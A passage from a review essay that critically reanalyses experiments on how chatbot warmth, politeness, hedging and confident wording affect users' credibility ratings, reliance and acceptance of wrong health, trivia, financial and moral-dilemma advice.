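*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) comes closer to Liao and Sundar's subject. Its 405 Polish-speaking participants, mostly women, each rated four health texts. The two true texts said that vitamin C does not prevent infections and that a warm foot bath can help with a fever. The two false ones promoted urine therapy and claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. Participants saw all four as online articles, as ChatGPT conversations or as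 forum posts.

| Average credibility (1 to 5) | Article | ChatGPT conversation | Forum post |
|---|---|---|---|
| True texts | 3.17 | 3.09 | 3.20 |
| False texts | 2.17 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Difference, as reported | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

Compared with the article, the chat format raised the ratings of false texts by nearly half a standard deviation and left those of true texts almost unchanged. A general readiness to believe the chatbot should have raised both, since the true texts were rated about 3 out of 5 and had plenty of room to rise. This looks more like a reduced ability to tell true texts from false ones than a greater willingness to believe both. The false texts in the chat format still scored below the midpoint of the scale, so participants on average still leaned towards disbelieving them, though less than in the article format.

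The study used only two false texts, so the result could depend on those particular claims. The formats also differed in more than conversation, since the article had a photograph and the forum showed a username that suggested medical expertise. Neither this study nor Anderl and colleagues' varied how friendly the chatbot was. Both are evidence about the effect of presenting answers as a chat, which may have little to do with the effect of greetings or sympathy.

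### The belief that machines lack human judgement

Liao and Sundar explain their result by the negative machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. They argue that an assistant that chats like a person triggers this assumption less, so people trust it more.

It isn't obvious why this should make a factual claim more believable, since whether ginger works better than chemotherapy is not a matter of subjective judgement or emotion. People may also see machines as more objective and accurate than humans, and a more human manner could weaken that favourable stereotype too. The theory alone therefore doesn't establish whether trust should rise or fall.

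Researchers usually test an explanation of this kind with a mediation analysis, which in its simplest form multiplies two estimates:

indirect effect = a × b

Here *a* is the effect of conversational style on the belief about machines, and *b* is the relationship between that belief and trust among people who used the same style. Because participants were randomly assigned to a style, *a* is a fair estimate of a causal effect, but *b* is only a correlation, like the one between perceived competence and reliance in Zhou and colleagues' game.

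The explanation also changed between versions of the study. An earlier conference abstract by Liao and Sundar, which describes the same design and number of participants, explains the result by the social presence heuristic, a shortcut people use when they feel they are dealing with another person. Both explanations could be right, since an assistant that feels like a person presumably seems less like a machine. But if ratings of the two are correlated, it will be hard to tell from a mediation analysis which one matters.

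The other experiments give some support to the social presence explanation. In Anderl and colleagues' first experiment, people who watched ChatGPT scored 3.7 out of 7 for the feeling of interacting with an intelligent being, compared with 2.5 for those who read Wikipedia. People who felt this more also found the information more credible, although Anderl and colleagues warn that the link may not be causal. The forum posts in the Polish study are harder to reconcile with the negative machine heuristic. They raised the credibility of false claims even more than the ChatGPT conversations did, but they were presented as written by people, so a weaker prejudice against machines can't explain their effect. The username that hinted at expertise might explain it.

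### Buttons for checking the answer

Liao and Sundar also tested whether giving people a way to check the answer would make them more sceptical. One group had no way to check it, and another saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A third group could click a button to see whether evidence supported the answer, and a fourth had to click such a button before continuing.

McVerry reports that the icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. When checking was optional, nearly half of people did it. Digital Trends puts the figure at exactly half and adds that just seeing an available button had almost no effect.

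People who chose to click the button may already have doubted the answer, so a lower rating from them doesn't show that checking made them more sceptical. Suppose 120 people have the optional button. Half doubt the answer from the start and rate its credibility 2 out of 7, while the other half believe it and rate it 4. If only the doubters click and checking changes nobody's mind, those who clicked will still average 2 and the others 4.

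A fair test would compare everyone who had the optional button, including those who ignored it, with everyone who had no button. In the example, both groups would average 3, which correctly shows no effect. But this test can easily miss a real benefit, because the people who ignore the button dilute it:

effect on the whole group = share who click × effect on those who click

If half the group clicks to check, and checking lowers those people's ratings by half a standard deviation, the average for the whole group falls by a quarter of a standard deviation. Each verification group in the experiment had roughly 120 people, and a quarter of a standard deviation is about the smallest difference that would be significant between two groups of that size. The experiment found that making a check available did little, but this could be because too few people used it, even if it helped those who did.

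The compulsory button avoids self-selection because participants were randomly assigned to it, and both doubters and believers clicked it. If their average rating was lower than that of people with no button, the requirement to check must have caused the drop. The abstract attributes the fall in credibility to "acting on" the check but doesn't separate the compulsory button from the optional one, so it is unclear how much of the evidence comes from the stronger comparison, between the compulsory button and no button.

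A compulsory check could also lower ratings regardless of the evidence it provides, because requiring people to check an answer before they continue suggests that the answer may be wrong. Some people will also click through without reading, as they do with cookie notices, so the average effect may understate the effect of careful checking.

Because every answer was false, an accurate check could only show that the assistant was wrong. A good verification tool should also reassure people when an answer is right, and one that made them doubt everything would replace overreliance with underreliance. Distinguishing a good tool from one that only creates doubt would again require true answers. Checking is also less conclusive on the open web, where the website visits that Yazan and colleagues logged did not reliably make people more accurate.

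### Friendly and scientific agents on coffee and the heart

Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, tested whether an agent's manner affects how often people open its sources. The study, from Delft University of Technology, was published in *Behaviour & Information Technology*. Unlike the studies of credibility ratings, it also tested what people concluded from the agent's answers.

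The 57 participants clicked through a prewritten conversation about coffee and heart health with either a friendly or a scientific agent. The friendly agent used emojis, jokes and informal language, and warned that unfiltered coffee could "mess up your cholesterol levels". The scientific agent used technical terms and statistics, and called filtered coffee "less atherogenic" (less likely to clog the arteries). Each agent gave three replies, one of which contained a factual error. Every reply had two links to mock web pages with accurate information, which participants could use to find the error. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions, with a small bonus for each correct answer.

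Degachi and colleagues predicted that people would rely more on the scientific agent and check it less, because it would seem more authoritative. In a separate test of the conversations, people rated the friendly agent as friendlier and the scientific one as more scientific. The study therefore compares warmth with technical authority, and it can't show how either affects users compared with a plain style.

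Two-thirds of the participants opened no links. Degachi and colleagues report that the others revisited the source pages more often with the friendly agent (p = 0.007), but the statistics behind this are not credible. They used Poisson regression, which models counts. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which the expected count changes, so the scientific agent's coefficient of −71.2 would mean dividing the expected number of visits by about 10³¹.

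An estimate like this usually means that a model is too complex for its data. This one has 18 coefficients for 57 people, and because it includes interactions, the coefficient for the agent applies only to people in one health-literacy group who score zero on the attitude scales. Poisson regression also assumes that the variance of the counts roughly equals their average. Here the average was 3.6 visits and the variance about 58, with four participants each loading source pages more than 20 times. When counts vary this much more than the model allows, the p-values are far too small. The finding that people with low health literacy checked the scientific agent more also has this weakness.

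The study found no significant difference between the two agents in how often participants agreed with them or answered correctly. This is weak evidence that tone makes no difference, because each person saw only one error. With about 28 people per agent, the margin of error on the difference in accepted errors would be roughly 26 percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed an effect large enough to matter. It also measured reliance simply as agreement, which can hide a rise in overreliance.

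Agreement didn't always reflect belief, either. One participant read the false claim that heart risks increase above 600 mg of caffeine, reasoned that 500 mg was close, and so answered the question correctly. Others received correct information and drew the wrong conclusion. Degachi and colleagues suggest that simple agreement may be a poor measure of reliance when people have to interpret detailed medical advice.

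Participants rated the two agents similarly on trust, even on the benevolence scale, where the friendly agent should have had an advantage. The friendly agent averaged 10.1 out of 15 on that scale, and the scientific agent averaged 10.6. Some participants liked the friendly agent's informality, while others found it inappropriate for a conversation about health.

Several participants said the links made them trust the agent more, even though they had not opened them. One was satisfied because the agent had provided sources, but admitted not double-checking them. Links may therefore do harm as well as good. If they reassure people who do not open them, those people could become more likely to accept a wrong answer than if the assistant had offered no sources.

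## Confident and hesitant wording

A greeting makes no claim about whether an answer is right, but "I'm certain" and "I'm not sure" do. If a chatbot hedges more often when it is wrong, users who heed its hedges will accept fewer errors. Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which a hedge should lower a user's confidence:

odds(right, given a hedge) = odds(right) × P(hedge, given right) / P(hedge, given wrong)

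Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. If it hedges on 15% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, it hedges on 12 of each, so a hedged answer is right half the time, while an unhedged answer is right about 89% of the time. If it instead hedges on 30% of both, a hedged answer is still right 80% of the time, and users have no reason to consider the wording when judging whether an answer is right. The same is true of a greeting that opens every answer, such as the "Amazing question!" in Yazan and colleagues' study, because it appears equally often with right and wrong answers.

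Some models' hedges are almost no help in judging whether an answer is correct. Rathi and colleagues had three models answer exam questions in five languages and say how sure they were. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded certain, but two Llama 3.1 models were about as accurate when they hedged as when they didn't. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

### Hedges on medical questions

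Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few of them could have answered from memory. Participants could use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers with links, attributed to a fictional search assistant. These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and four were right and four were wrong.

One group saw plain answers that began with "Yes" or "No". For a second group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For a third, half opened with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of the text was identical. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

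| | No AI | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 114 | 104 | 92 | 94 |
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Final answer correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Reported doing their own internet search | 92.9% | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% |
| Willingness to use the system (out of 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

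First-person hedges significantly reduced users' agreement with the AI (p < 0.05) and raised their accuracy (p < 0.01) compared with plain answers. Impersonal hedges also reduced agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. People without the AI were the most accurate, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

The percentages are estimates from statistical models for a typical participant and question, and they can be far from the raw figures. For example, people clicked a link for 31 to 35% of answers, but the estimate was 3 to 7%.

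The evidence is mixed on whether first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones, as Kim and colleagues conclude. The two hedged groups differed significantly only in how willing they were to use the system, not in agreement or accuracy. Comparisons of hedged and unhedged answers within each group suggest that impersonal hedges have the stronger effect on agreement. Impersonal hedges cut agreement from 84.7% to 70.9% (p < 0.01), while first-person hedges cut it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not significant.

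### Fewer accepted errors, and the cost on right answers

In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues separated the questions the AI answered correctly from those it got wrong. The table converts their accuracy figures into acceptance rates and adds d′ and c. The first row shows how often people without the AI gave the same answers as the AI.

| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | d′ | c |
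|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 1.15 | −0.20 |
| Plain answers | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

Seeing the AI's plain answers raised the share of people who ended up with its wrong answers from 35% to 67%. The hedged and unhedged rows average about 52% for the first-person group and 60% for the impersonal group. By this rough calculation, first-person hedges undid nearly half of the increase, and impersonal hedges about a quarter.

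Neither hedged group accepted fewer right answers overall than the plain group did. But within each hedged group, hedging lowered acceptance of right answers, by 3 points when the hedge was in the first person and by nearly 12 when it was impersonal. This drop doesn't show in the overall figures because both groups accepted unhedged right answers more often than the plain group did. Perhaps an unhedged "Yes" sounds surer from a system that sometimes hedges, much as players in Zhou and colleagues' Rel-A.I. game judged a phrase against how the agent usually spoke.

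Randomly placed hedges can't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, so they should make people more cautious without changing their sensitivity. The first-person group fits this prediction well: caution (c) rose by 0.20 and sensitivity (d′) hardly changed. In the impersonal group, c rose more and d′ fell, but the fall may be due to chance because there were only four right and four wrong answers per person.

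Extra caution pays only if the system is wrong often enough. A first-person hedge prevented 8.4 points of overreliance and cost 3.0 points of correct acceptance, so it improves accuracy if the system is right less than

8.4 / (8.4 + 3.0) ≈ 74%

of the time. For impersonal hedges the limit is about 57%. If a system were right 90% of the time, hedging every answer would lower its users' accuracy by about 2 points with the first-person wording and 9 points with the impersonal one.

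Users would be much better at telling right answers from wrong ones if only the wrong ones were hedged. Combining the first-person group's acceptance of unhedged right answers (92.2%) with its acceptance of hedged wrong ones (48.0%) gives a d′ of 1.47, higher than any figure in the table. Users might also learn that hedges signal wrong answers and heed them more. The hint of doubt in the polite false answer about Hearst Castle may have helped Pak and colleagues' students in this way.

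The first-person group was correct on 75.7% of questions with a hedged answer and 73.6% of those without, so most of its advantage over the plain group doesn't come from the hedged answers themselves. Seeing "I'm not sure" may have made people warier of the whole system, which would fit their lower willingness to use it. The groups could also have differed for other reasons, since the researchers excluded 252 of 656 people for failing quality checks.

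The hedges also replaced the opening "Yes" or "No", which made the verdict less obvious as well as less confident. Someone skimming might have been less likely to adopt a hedged answer just because the verdict was harder to spot. Keeping the verdict, as in "Yes, but I'm not sure", would separate the two explanations.

Hedges seem to have encouraged checking too. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet themselves on 34% of questions with a hedged answer and 23% of the others (p < 0.01). Participants in the impersonal group spent about 20% longer on questions with hedged answers. Sohn, Hong and Park similarly report in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* that "I'm not sure" raised the rate at which people opened a chatbot's source from 30% to 70%, but their pilot had only six participants.

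### Marking uncertain words, steps or whole answers

A long answer may be solid in one sentence and doubtful in the next, and a single hedge can't show which is which. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detail helps. Their design closely follows that of Kim and colleagues, with eight yes-or-no medical questions, half of them answered wrongly, and access to links and web search. The 192 participants, most of them graduates, saw answers from GPT-4o-mini with one of three displays or with no uncertainty information:

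- a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram of the answer's reasoning, with a score for the main claim and for each argument for or against it (the "relation level")
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had been less certain which word to produce

| | No display | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
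| Accepts right advice | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Accepts wrong advice | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Final answer correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| d′ (calculated) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| c (calculated) | −0.49 | −0.43 | −0.48 | −0.69 |

Shading individual words the model was uncertain about was meant to warn people, but it significantly raised their agreement with the answers (p ≤ 0.05). Acceptance rose by about 6 points for both right and wrong answers, so the shading seems to have made people more willing to accept any answer without changing how well they spotted errors. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level cues reassure people. Shading a few words may imply that the rest of the answer is sound, just as the occasional hedge in Kim and colleagues' experiment may have made unhedged answers sound surer. The model's uncertainty about its next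 word is also a poor guide to truth, because it can be high when a true statement could be phrased in several ways and low when a statement is false.

The reasoning diagram left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. Participants clicked links on 31.8% of questions when they saw the diagram and 55.7% with no display. They searched the web on 24.7% of questions with the diagram and 34.2% without a display. One participant who saw the diagram said the tool had already summarised all the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues think people treated the diagram itself as a form of checking, much as some of Degachi and colleagues' participants found links reassuring without opening them.

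None of the displays improved accuracy. The bar for the whole answer was the most like a spoken hedge, but people who saw it accepted slightly more wrong answers than people who saw no display. That difference has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, so the bar could have had a modest benefit, but it is unlikely to have helped as much as Kim and colleagues' first-person hedges. The scores may explain this result, because the researchers deliberately left them uncorrected and models often give high confidence scores to wrong answers.

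The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Acceptance of wrong answers without a display is 51.7% in the paper's text but 47.2% in its table, and one interval for link clicks extends above 100%. With ten outcomes and three displays compared with the baseline, one or two significant differences would be likely by chance. The displays also differed in more than their level of detail, since the diagram set out arguments that the other groups did not see in that form. Because all three displays presented uncertainty as graphics and numbers, the study doesn't show what effect a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure" would have.

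### Confident wording in other languages

The effect of wording is much larger when people have little other information. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on trivia replies 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. That is enough to show the 92-point gap between the first and last phrases, but too few to rank similar phrases.

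Rathi and colleagues used the hidden-answer game from Rel-A.I. to test whether this holds in other languages. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Everyone played 30 rounds in English and 30 in the other language, so the researchers could compare the same person's decisions in both.

Players relied on confident wording 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues attribute this to the habitual use of hedges in Japanese, which makes any one hedge weaker evidence of doubt. GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese, but people discounted the hedges. A warning that works on English speakers, such as Kim and colleagues' "I'm not sure", might therefore be less effective in Japanese.

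The paper combines these results with the models' error rates to estimate what it calls overreliance risk:

risk = P(rely, given confident wording) × P(wrong, given confident wording)

GPT-4o's answers that sounded certain were wrong 11.3% of the time in English and 14.9% in Japanese. Multiplying these error rates by how often users relied on such answers gives the risk of relying on a wrong answer, which is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. For the smaller Llama model, the risk in Japanese is 55%.

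These figures are forecasts, not counts of errors that people accepted. The reliance rates come from geography trivia and the error rates from multiple-choice exams, so the calculation assumes that neither rate would change if both were measured on the same questions. It also assumes that people would accept wrong answers as readily as right ones, which is true by design when the answer is hidden but not when people can read it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 88.5% of the plain answers that were right and 67.0% of those that were wrong.

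### Longer explanations sound more likely to be right

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied both the confidence wording and the length of AI explanations in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. In the main experiment, 179 people each saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and rated the probability that each answer was right. The explanations sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and came in three lengths: a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" (about 9 words), a short explanation (24 to 34 words) or a long one (64 to 115 words).

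People gave higher ratings to explanations that sounded surer and to longer ones. Steyvers and colleagues report the evidence as Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit a real difference than no difference. The factor was 25 for long explanations compared with short ones, and more than 100 for short explanations compared with bare statements.

The extra text did not help people judge the answers. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing, and if the ratings follow two equally wide bell curves, it converts to sensitivity as

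d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

The average AUC, which measures how well users' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements (d′ of about 0.14 and 0.25). The Bayes factor of 0.23 favours no difference by about 4 to 1. Longer explanations therefore raised confidence in right and wrong answers alike, as a more lenient criterion would.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its own answer. They did this by selecting the ratings in their existing data where the two matched, rather than by running a new experiment. In that subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models. However, the explanations differed in content as well as in how confident they sounded. Some of the unsure ones gave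 reasons for doubt, for example that two carts in a physics problem might not be moving in the same direction.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' ratings but not their accuracy when they also picked their own option on the multiple-choice questions. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. They were more or less sensible about which answers to doubt, but they had no better answers to replace them with. Kim and colleagues' participants had only two options and could search the web, so well-placed doubt was far more useful to them.

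Warm replies tend to be longer than neutral ones, because a greeting, a compliment and an offer of help all add words unless the writer cuts something else. If length alone makes an answer seem more likely to be right, an effect of length could look like an effect of warmth in a study that compares a long warm reply with a short neutral one.

How much of a problem this is depends on what the extra words are. Steyvers and colleagues added at least 15 words of explanation, and a few words of courtesy may not have the same effect. Length also can't explain why the students in Pak and colleagues' study accepted fewer errors from the polite chatbot, since its slightly longer answers should have increased acceptance. Length more plausibly contributed to Yazan and colleagues' result.

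Friendly phrases, such as an enthusiastic "Absolutely!", can also sound confident. The clearest way to separate warmth from confidence is to vary them independently. In the coughing example, one group would read "What a thoughtful question! I'm not sure, but coughing hard may help", and a second would read the same hedged advice without the compliment. Two more groups would read confident versions of these replies, and neutral filler would keep all four the same length. If the compliment raised acceptance by the same amount in the hedged and confident versions, its effect could not depend on how confident the chatbot sounded.

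### Confidence and warmth on the same outcomes

When the answer is hidden, confident wording affects reliance far more than warmth does. In the Rel-A.I. game, switching from unsure to confident phrases raised reliance by about 80 points, while adding a greeting raised it by less than 3. The comparison somewhat favors confidence, since the phrases ranged from one extreme to the other while the greetings were mild.

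The gap disappears when people can read the answer and the outcome is how often they accept a wrong one:

| Study | Change in wording | Accepts wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | First-person hedges on half the answers | 67% → about 52% |
| Kim and colleagues | Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 67% → about 60% |
| Yazan and colleagues | Warm instead of neutral | 35% → 53% |
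| Pak and colleagues | Polite instead of neutral | 83% → 67% |

The first three rows are estimates for a typical participant, and the last compares group averages. All are imprecise, and they give no reason to think that hedges change overreliance more than a warm or polite tone does.

Results on confident wording are more consistent, but mainly for other outcomes. In three papers, all co-authored by Kaitlyn Zhou, more confident wording made people rely more on answers they could not see. Steyvers and colleagues found the same pattern in ratings with three models. The reduction that Kim and colleagues found has less support for errors that people could have caught by reading the answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, hedged explanations barely improved error detection over neutral ones, and Villavicencio and colleagues' uncertainty bar did not reduce overreliance.

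## Warm advice on judgement calls, money and risk

In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew the right answer, so they could tell when people had accepted a wrong one. But people also ask chatbots which shares to buy or whether to report a dishonest boss. The best answer to such questions may be disputed or only become clear years later. Because users can't easily check this advice, tone might influence them more.

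Four experiments are relevant, though none counted how often users accepted incorrect advice. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) compared two AI advisers with different personalities. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested a chatbot that argued against experts in a warm or neutral tone. *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (Oleksa, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, used moral dilemmas. *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice* (Su, 2026), a thesis at the University of Washington, varied how risky the situation was.

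| | Same advice in each tone? | Was any of it wrong? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takayanagi and colleagues | No | Sometimes one-sided, but errors not counted | Ranking of shares for an invented investor |
| Yazan and colleagues | Same arguments, worded live | No right answer | Yes-or-no decision without consequences |
| Oleksa | Same position, but arguments written live | No right answer | Change of opinion on a 0–100 scale |
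| Su | Nearly | No | Intention to follow the advice |

### A cheerful adviser that passed over the drawbacks

Takayanagi and colleagues recruited 32 people at a university for the personality experiment and kept 31. Each played an investor described in a short text, such as someone who wants steady dividends. An adviser running on the language model Llama 3.1 8B asked about the investor's preferences and then discussed four companies, one at a time. Participants ranked the companies by how much they wanted to invest in each, then repeated the exercise with the other adviser. The correct ranking came from a financial expert's scores of how well each company suited the investor.

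The researchers told one adviser to be extroverted, agreeable and open, but low in conscientiousness and neuroticism. They gave the other, "conscientious" adviser the opposite level of each trait. Participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser (5.46 out of 7, against 4.89; p = 0.005).

The abstract also reports higher satisfaction and emotional trust, but the difference in satisfaction was not significant (p = 0.179), and emotional trust was significantly higher only among participants whose preferences both advisers had recorded reasonably well (p = 0.034). The average ratings are all multiples of 1/26 in the full comparison and 1/17 in the smaller one, which suggests that they come from 26 and 17 participants rather than 31.

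The evidence that the extroverted adviser gave worse guidance is weaker. Takayanagi and colleagues compared each participant's ranking with the expert's using Spearman's ρ. For four companies without ties, this is

ρ = 1 − Σd²/10

where d is the difference between the two ranks of a company. A perfect match scores 1, a reversed ranking −1, and random rankings average 0. The average was 0.12 with the extroverted adviser and 0.26 with the conscientious one. Swapping two neighbouring companies changes ρ by at least 0.2, so the gap amounts to less than one such swap per person.

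Takayanagi and colleagues report no significance test for this gap. Random rankings of four companies have a standard deviation of about 0.58. If the participants' rankings varied about as much, and we treat the two sets as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.58² / 31) ≈ 0.15

The gap of 0.14 is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Participants preferred the extroverted adviser, but the experiment doesn't firmly establish that its guidance was worse.

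Even if it was, tone might not be the reason, because the personalities also changed what the advisers told people. The extroverted adviser used more positive words, and the conscientious one used more negative and uncertain words. Takayanagi and colleagues read the conversations and found that the extroverted adviser concentrated on a company's strengths and overlooked serious drawbacks, as might be expected of a model instructed to be low in conscientiousness. Someone who never hears about a company's debts may rank it too highly, whatever the adviser's tone. The same problem arises when training a model to be warm also lowers its accuracy.

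The advisers also differed in apparent confidence. Seven of the 31 participants described the extroverted adviser as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the conscientious one as analytical but less confident.

A parallel experiment with 29 other people gives better evidence that users can't easily judge financial advice. One adviser had information about the investor's preferences and the other did not. When the informed adviser had understood those preferences, participants' rankings were significantly better than with the uninformed one (ρ = 0.48, against 0.11). When it had misunderstood them, ρ fell to −0.23. Yet participants rated both advisers about the same on six of seven questions, including the two about trust.

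University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* describes a similar problem with detecting bias. In a study of 254 people, participants trusted a chatbot more after trying to expose its faults, whether or not they found any. But the article mentions no comparison of tones, so it's unclear whether a polished manner was responsible.

### Arguing against experts

Yazan and colleagues had 407 British participants read about a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside a budget for the project's risks, which would leave less money for other services. Participants said whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant running on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, they gave their decision and confidence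 rating again.

The assistant used the same prewritten arguments with everyone. The warm version added emojis and a greeting that praised the question, much like the warm chatbot in the same researchers' search experiment. In each tone group, half the participants also got explanations tailored to their job, studies or hobbies. Warm and neutral answers were equally long, so length can't explain any difference. Participants noticed the warmth, rating the warm assistant 5.41 out of 7 and the neutral one 4.49.

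The assistant seems to have influenced many decisions, but its tone made almost no difference. Across the tailored and untailored versions, 80 of the 140 people who had approved the budget rejected it after talking to the neutral assistant (57.1%). With the warm assistant, 86 of 151 did (57.0%). The margin of error on the difference is about 11 percentage points either way, which rules out a very large effect but not one as big as the roughly 10-point rise in accepted errors estimated from the search experiment.

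Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to accepting it. This imbalance suggests that the assistant's arguments were persuasive, although the study had no comparison group that reconsidered the budget without talking to an assistant. Yazan and colleagues count a switch to rejection as reliance, but they can't count it as overreliance because they designed the scenario so that neither the experts nor the assistant had the correct answer.

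Confidence in the experts gave a more complicated result:

| Average fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Neutral | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Not tailored to the participant | 11.5 | 4.0 |
| Tailored to the participant | 4.4 | 8.2 |

Without tailoring, warmth made the assistant 7.7 points less persuasive after adjustment for participants' characteristics (p = 0.022). With tailoring, warmth made it 4.0 points more persuasive, but that difference was not significant. Averaged over both conditions, warmth reduced persuasion by 1.9 points, which was also not significant (p = 0.431).

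Yazan and colleagues suggest that emojis made the warm assistant seem less competent, or that praise looked like an attempt to persuade, but they did not test either explanation. Ratings of the assistant's honesty and integrity were slightly higher for the neutral, untailored version, but the difference was not statistically significant. The estimate for warmth without tailoring is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 14 points. The result gives some reason to doubt that praise and emojis always make advice more persuasive, but a repeat of the experiment might well find a smaller effect.

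### Moral dilemmas and a personal tone

Oleksa's thesis tested parasocial cues, phrasing that suggests a personal bond. Its 108 participants considered four dilemmas. One was whether the last intensive-care bed should go to a 72-year-old with a 65% chance of survival or a 34-year-old parent with a 45% chance. Participants marked their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and could then revise it.

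The chatbot wrote in one of three styles. The neutral style was formal and impersonal, the warm style addressed the participant directly in a caring way, and the third treated the dilemma as something "we" were working through together. In every style, the chatbot argued for a position about 15 to 20 points from the participant's own. Oleksa measured how far people moved towards it with a standard ratio, the weight of advice:

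weight of advice = (final opinion − first opinion) / (chatbot's position − first opinion)

If someone starts at 70, the chatbot argues for 50 and the person ends at 65, the weight is −5 / −20 = 0.25.

| | Neutral | Warm | "We" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 37 | 37 | 34 |
| Average weight of advice | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Perceived warmth (out of 7) | 4.37 | 4.04 | 4.16 |

The three styles did not differ significantly in weight of advice (p = 0.254). The estimated advantage of warmth over the neutral style is 0.065 (95% interval about −0.08 to 0.21). If the advice is 20 points from a user's initial estimate, this interval means that warmth could make the user move anywhere from about 2 points less to 4 points more toward it.

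The dilemmas had no right answers, and the chatbot's exact position was arbitrary. It always argued in the same direction on a given dilemma, but its position depended on where the participant had started, so it could tell one person that 50 was the most defensible position and another that 70 was. Moving towards that number shows that people were influenced, although the arguments for it may have been reasonable.

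Participants did not rate the warm chatbot as warmer, so the manipulation check failed and the thesis provides little evidence about what happens when people do notice warmth. Participants may have missed the warmth because it was much subtler than praise and emojis. The chatbot was instructed to express warmth through word choice rather than declare its empathy, and to avoid phrases that sounded scripted or sycophantic. Oleksa also suggests that the neutral chatbot may have seemed fairly warm, and that people may have forgotten the tone by the time they rated it.

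Participants did talk longer with the warm chatbot, taking a median of three conversational turns compared with one for each of the other styles (p < 0.001). However, people who talked longer did not move further towards the chatbot's position. A company that judged a warm tone by how long users kept talking would see a clear benefit, even if the tone had no effect on users' decisions.

In an exploratory analysis, warmth had a larger effect on people who were less confident in their first opinion (0.28, against 0.11 for the neutral style; p = 0.031). This would fit the idea that tone matters most when people are unsure. But Oleksa made about sixteen such comparisons, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 56%. The result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The "low-confidence" group included everyone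 whose average confidence was below 8.25 out of 10, so many of them may have felt fairly sure.

Almost all of the difference between warm and neutral phrasing came from one dilemma, about an accountant deciding whether to report her boss. The weight of advice is unreliable for this dilemma because the chatbot argued for a higher number and could not go above 100. If someone started at 97, the chatbot could only recommend 100, and moving those three points would count as accepting the advice completely. Oleksa had to drop 31% of the answers to this dilemma because the chatbot's position matched the participant's.

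### Feeling supported when the risk is low or high

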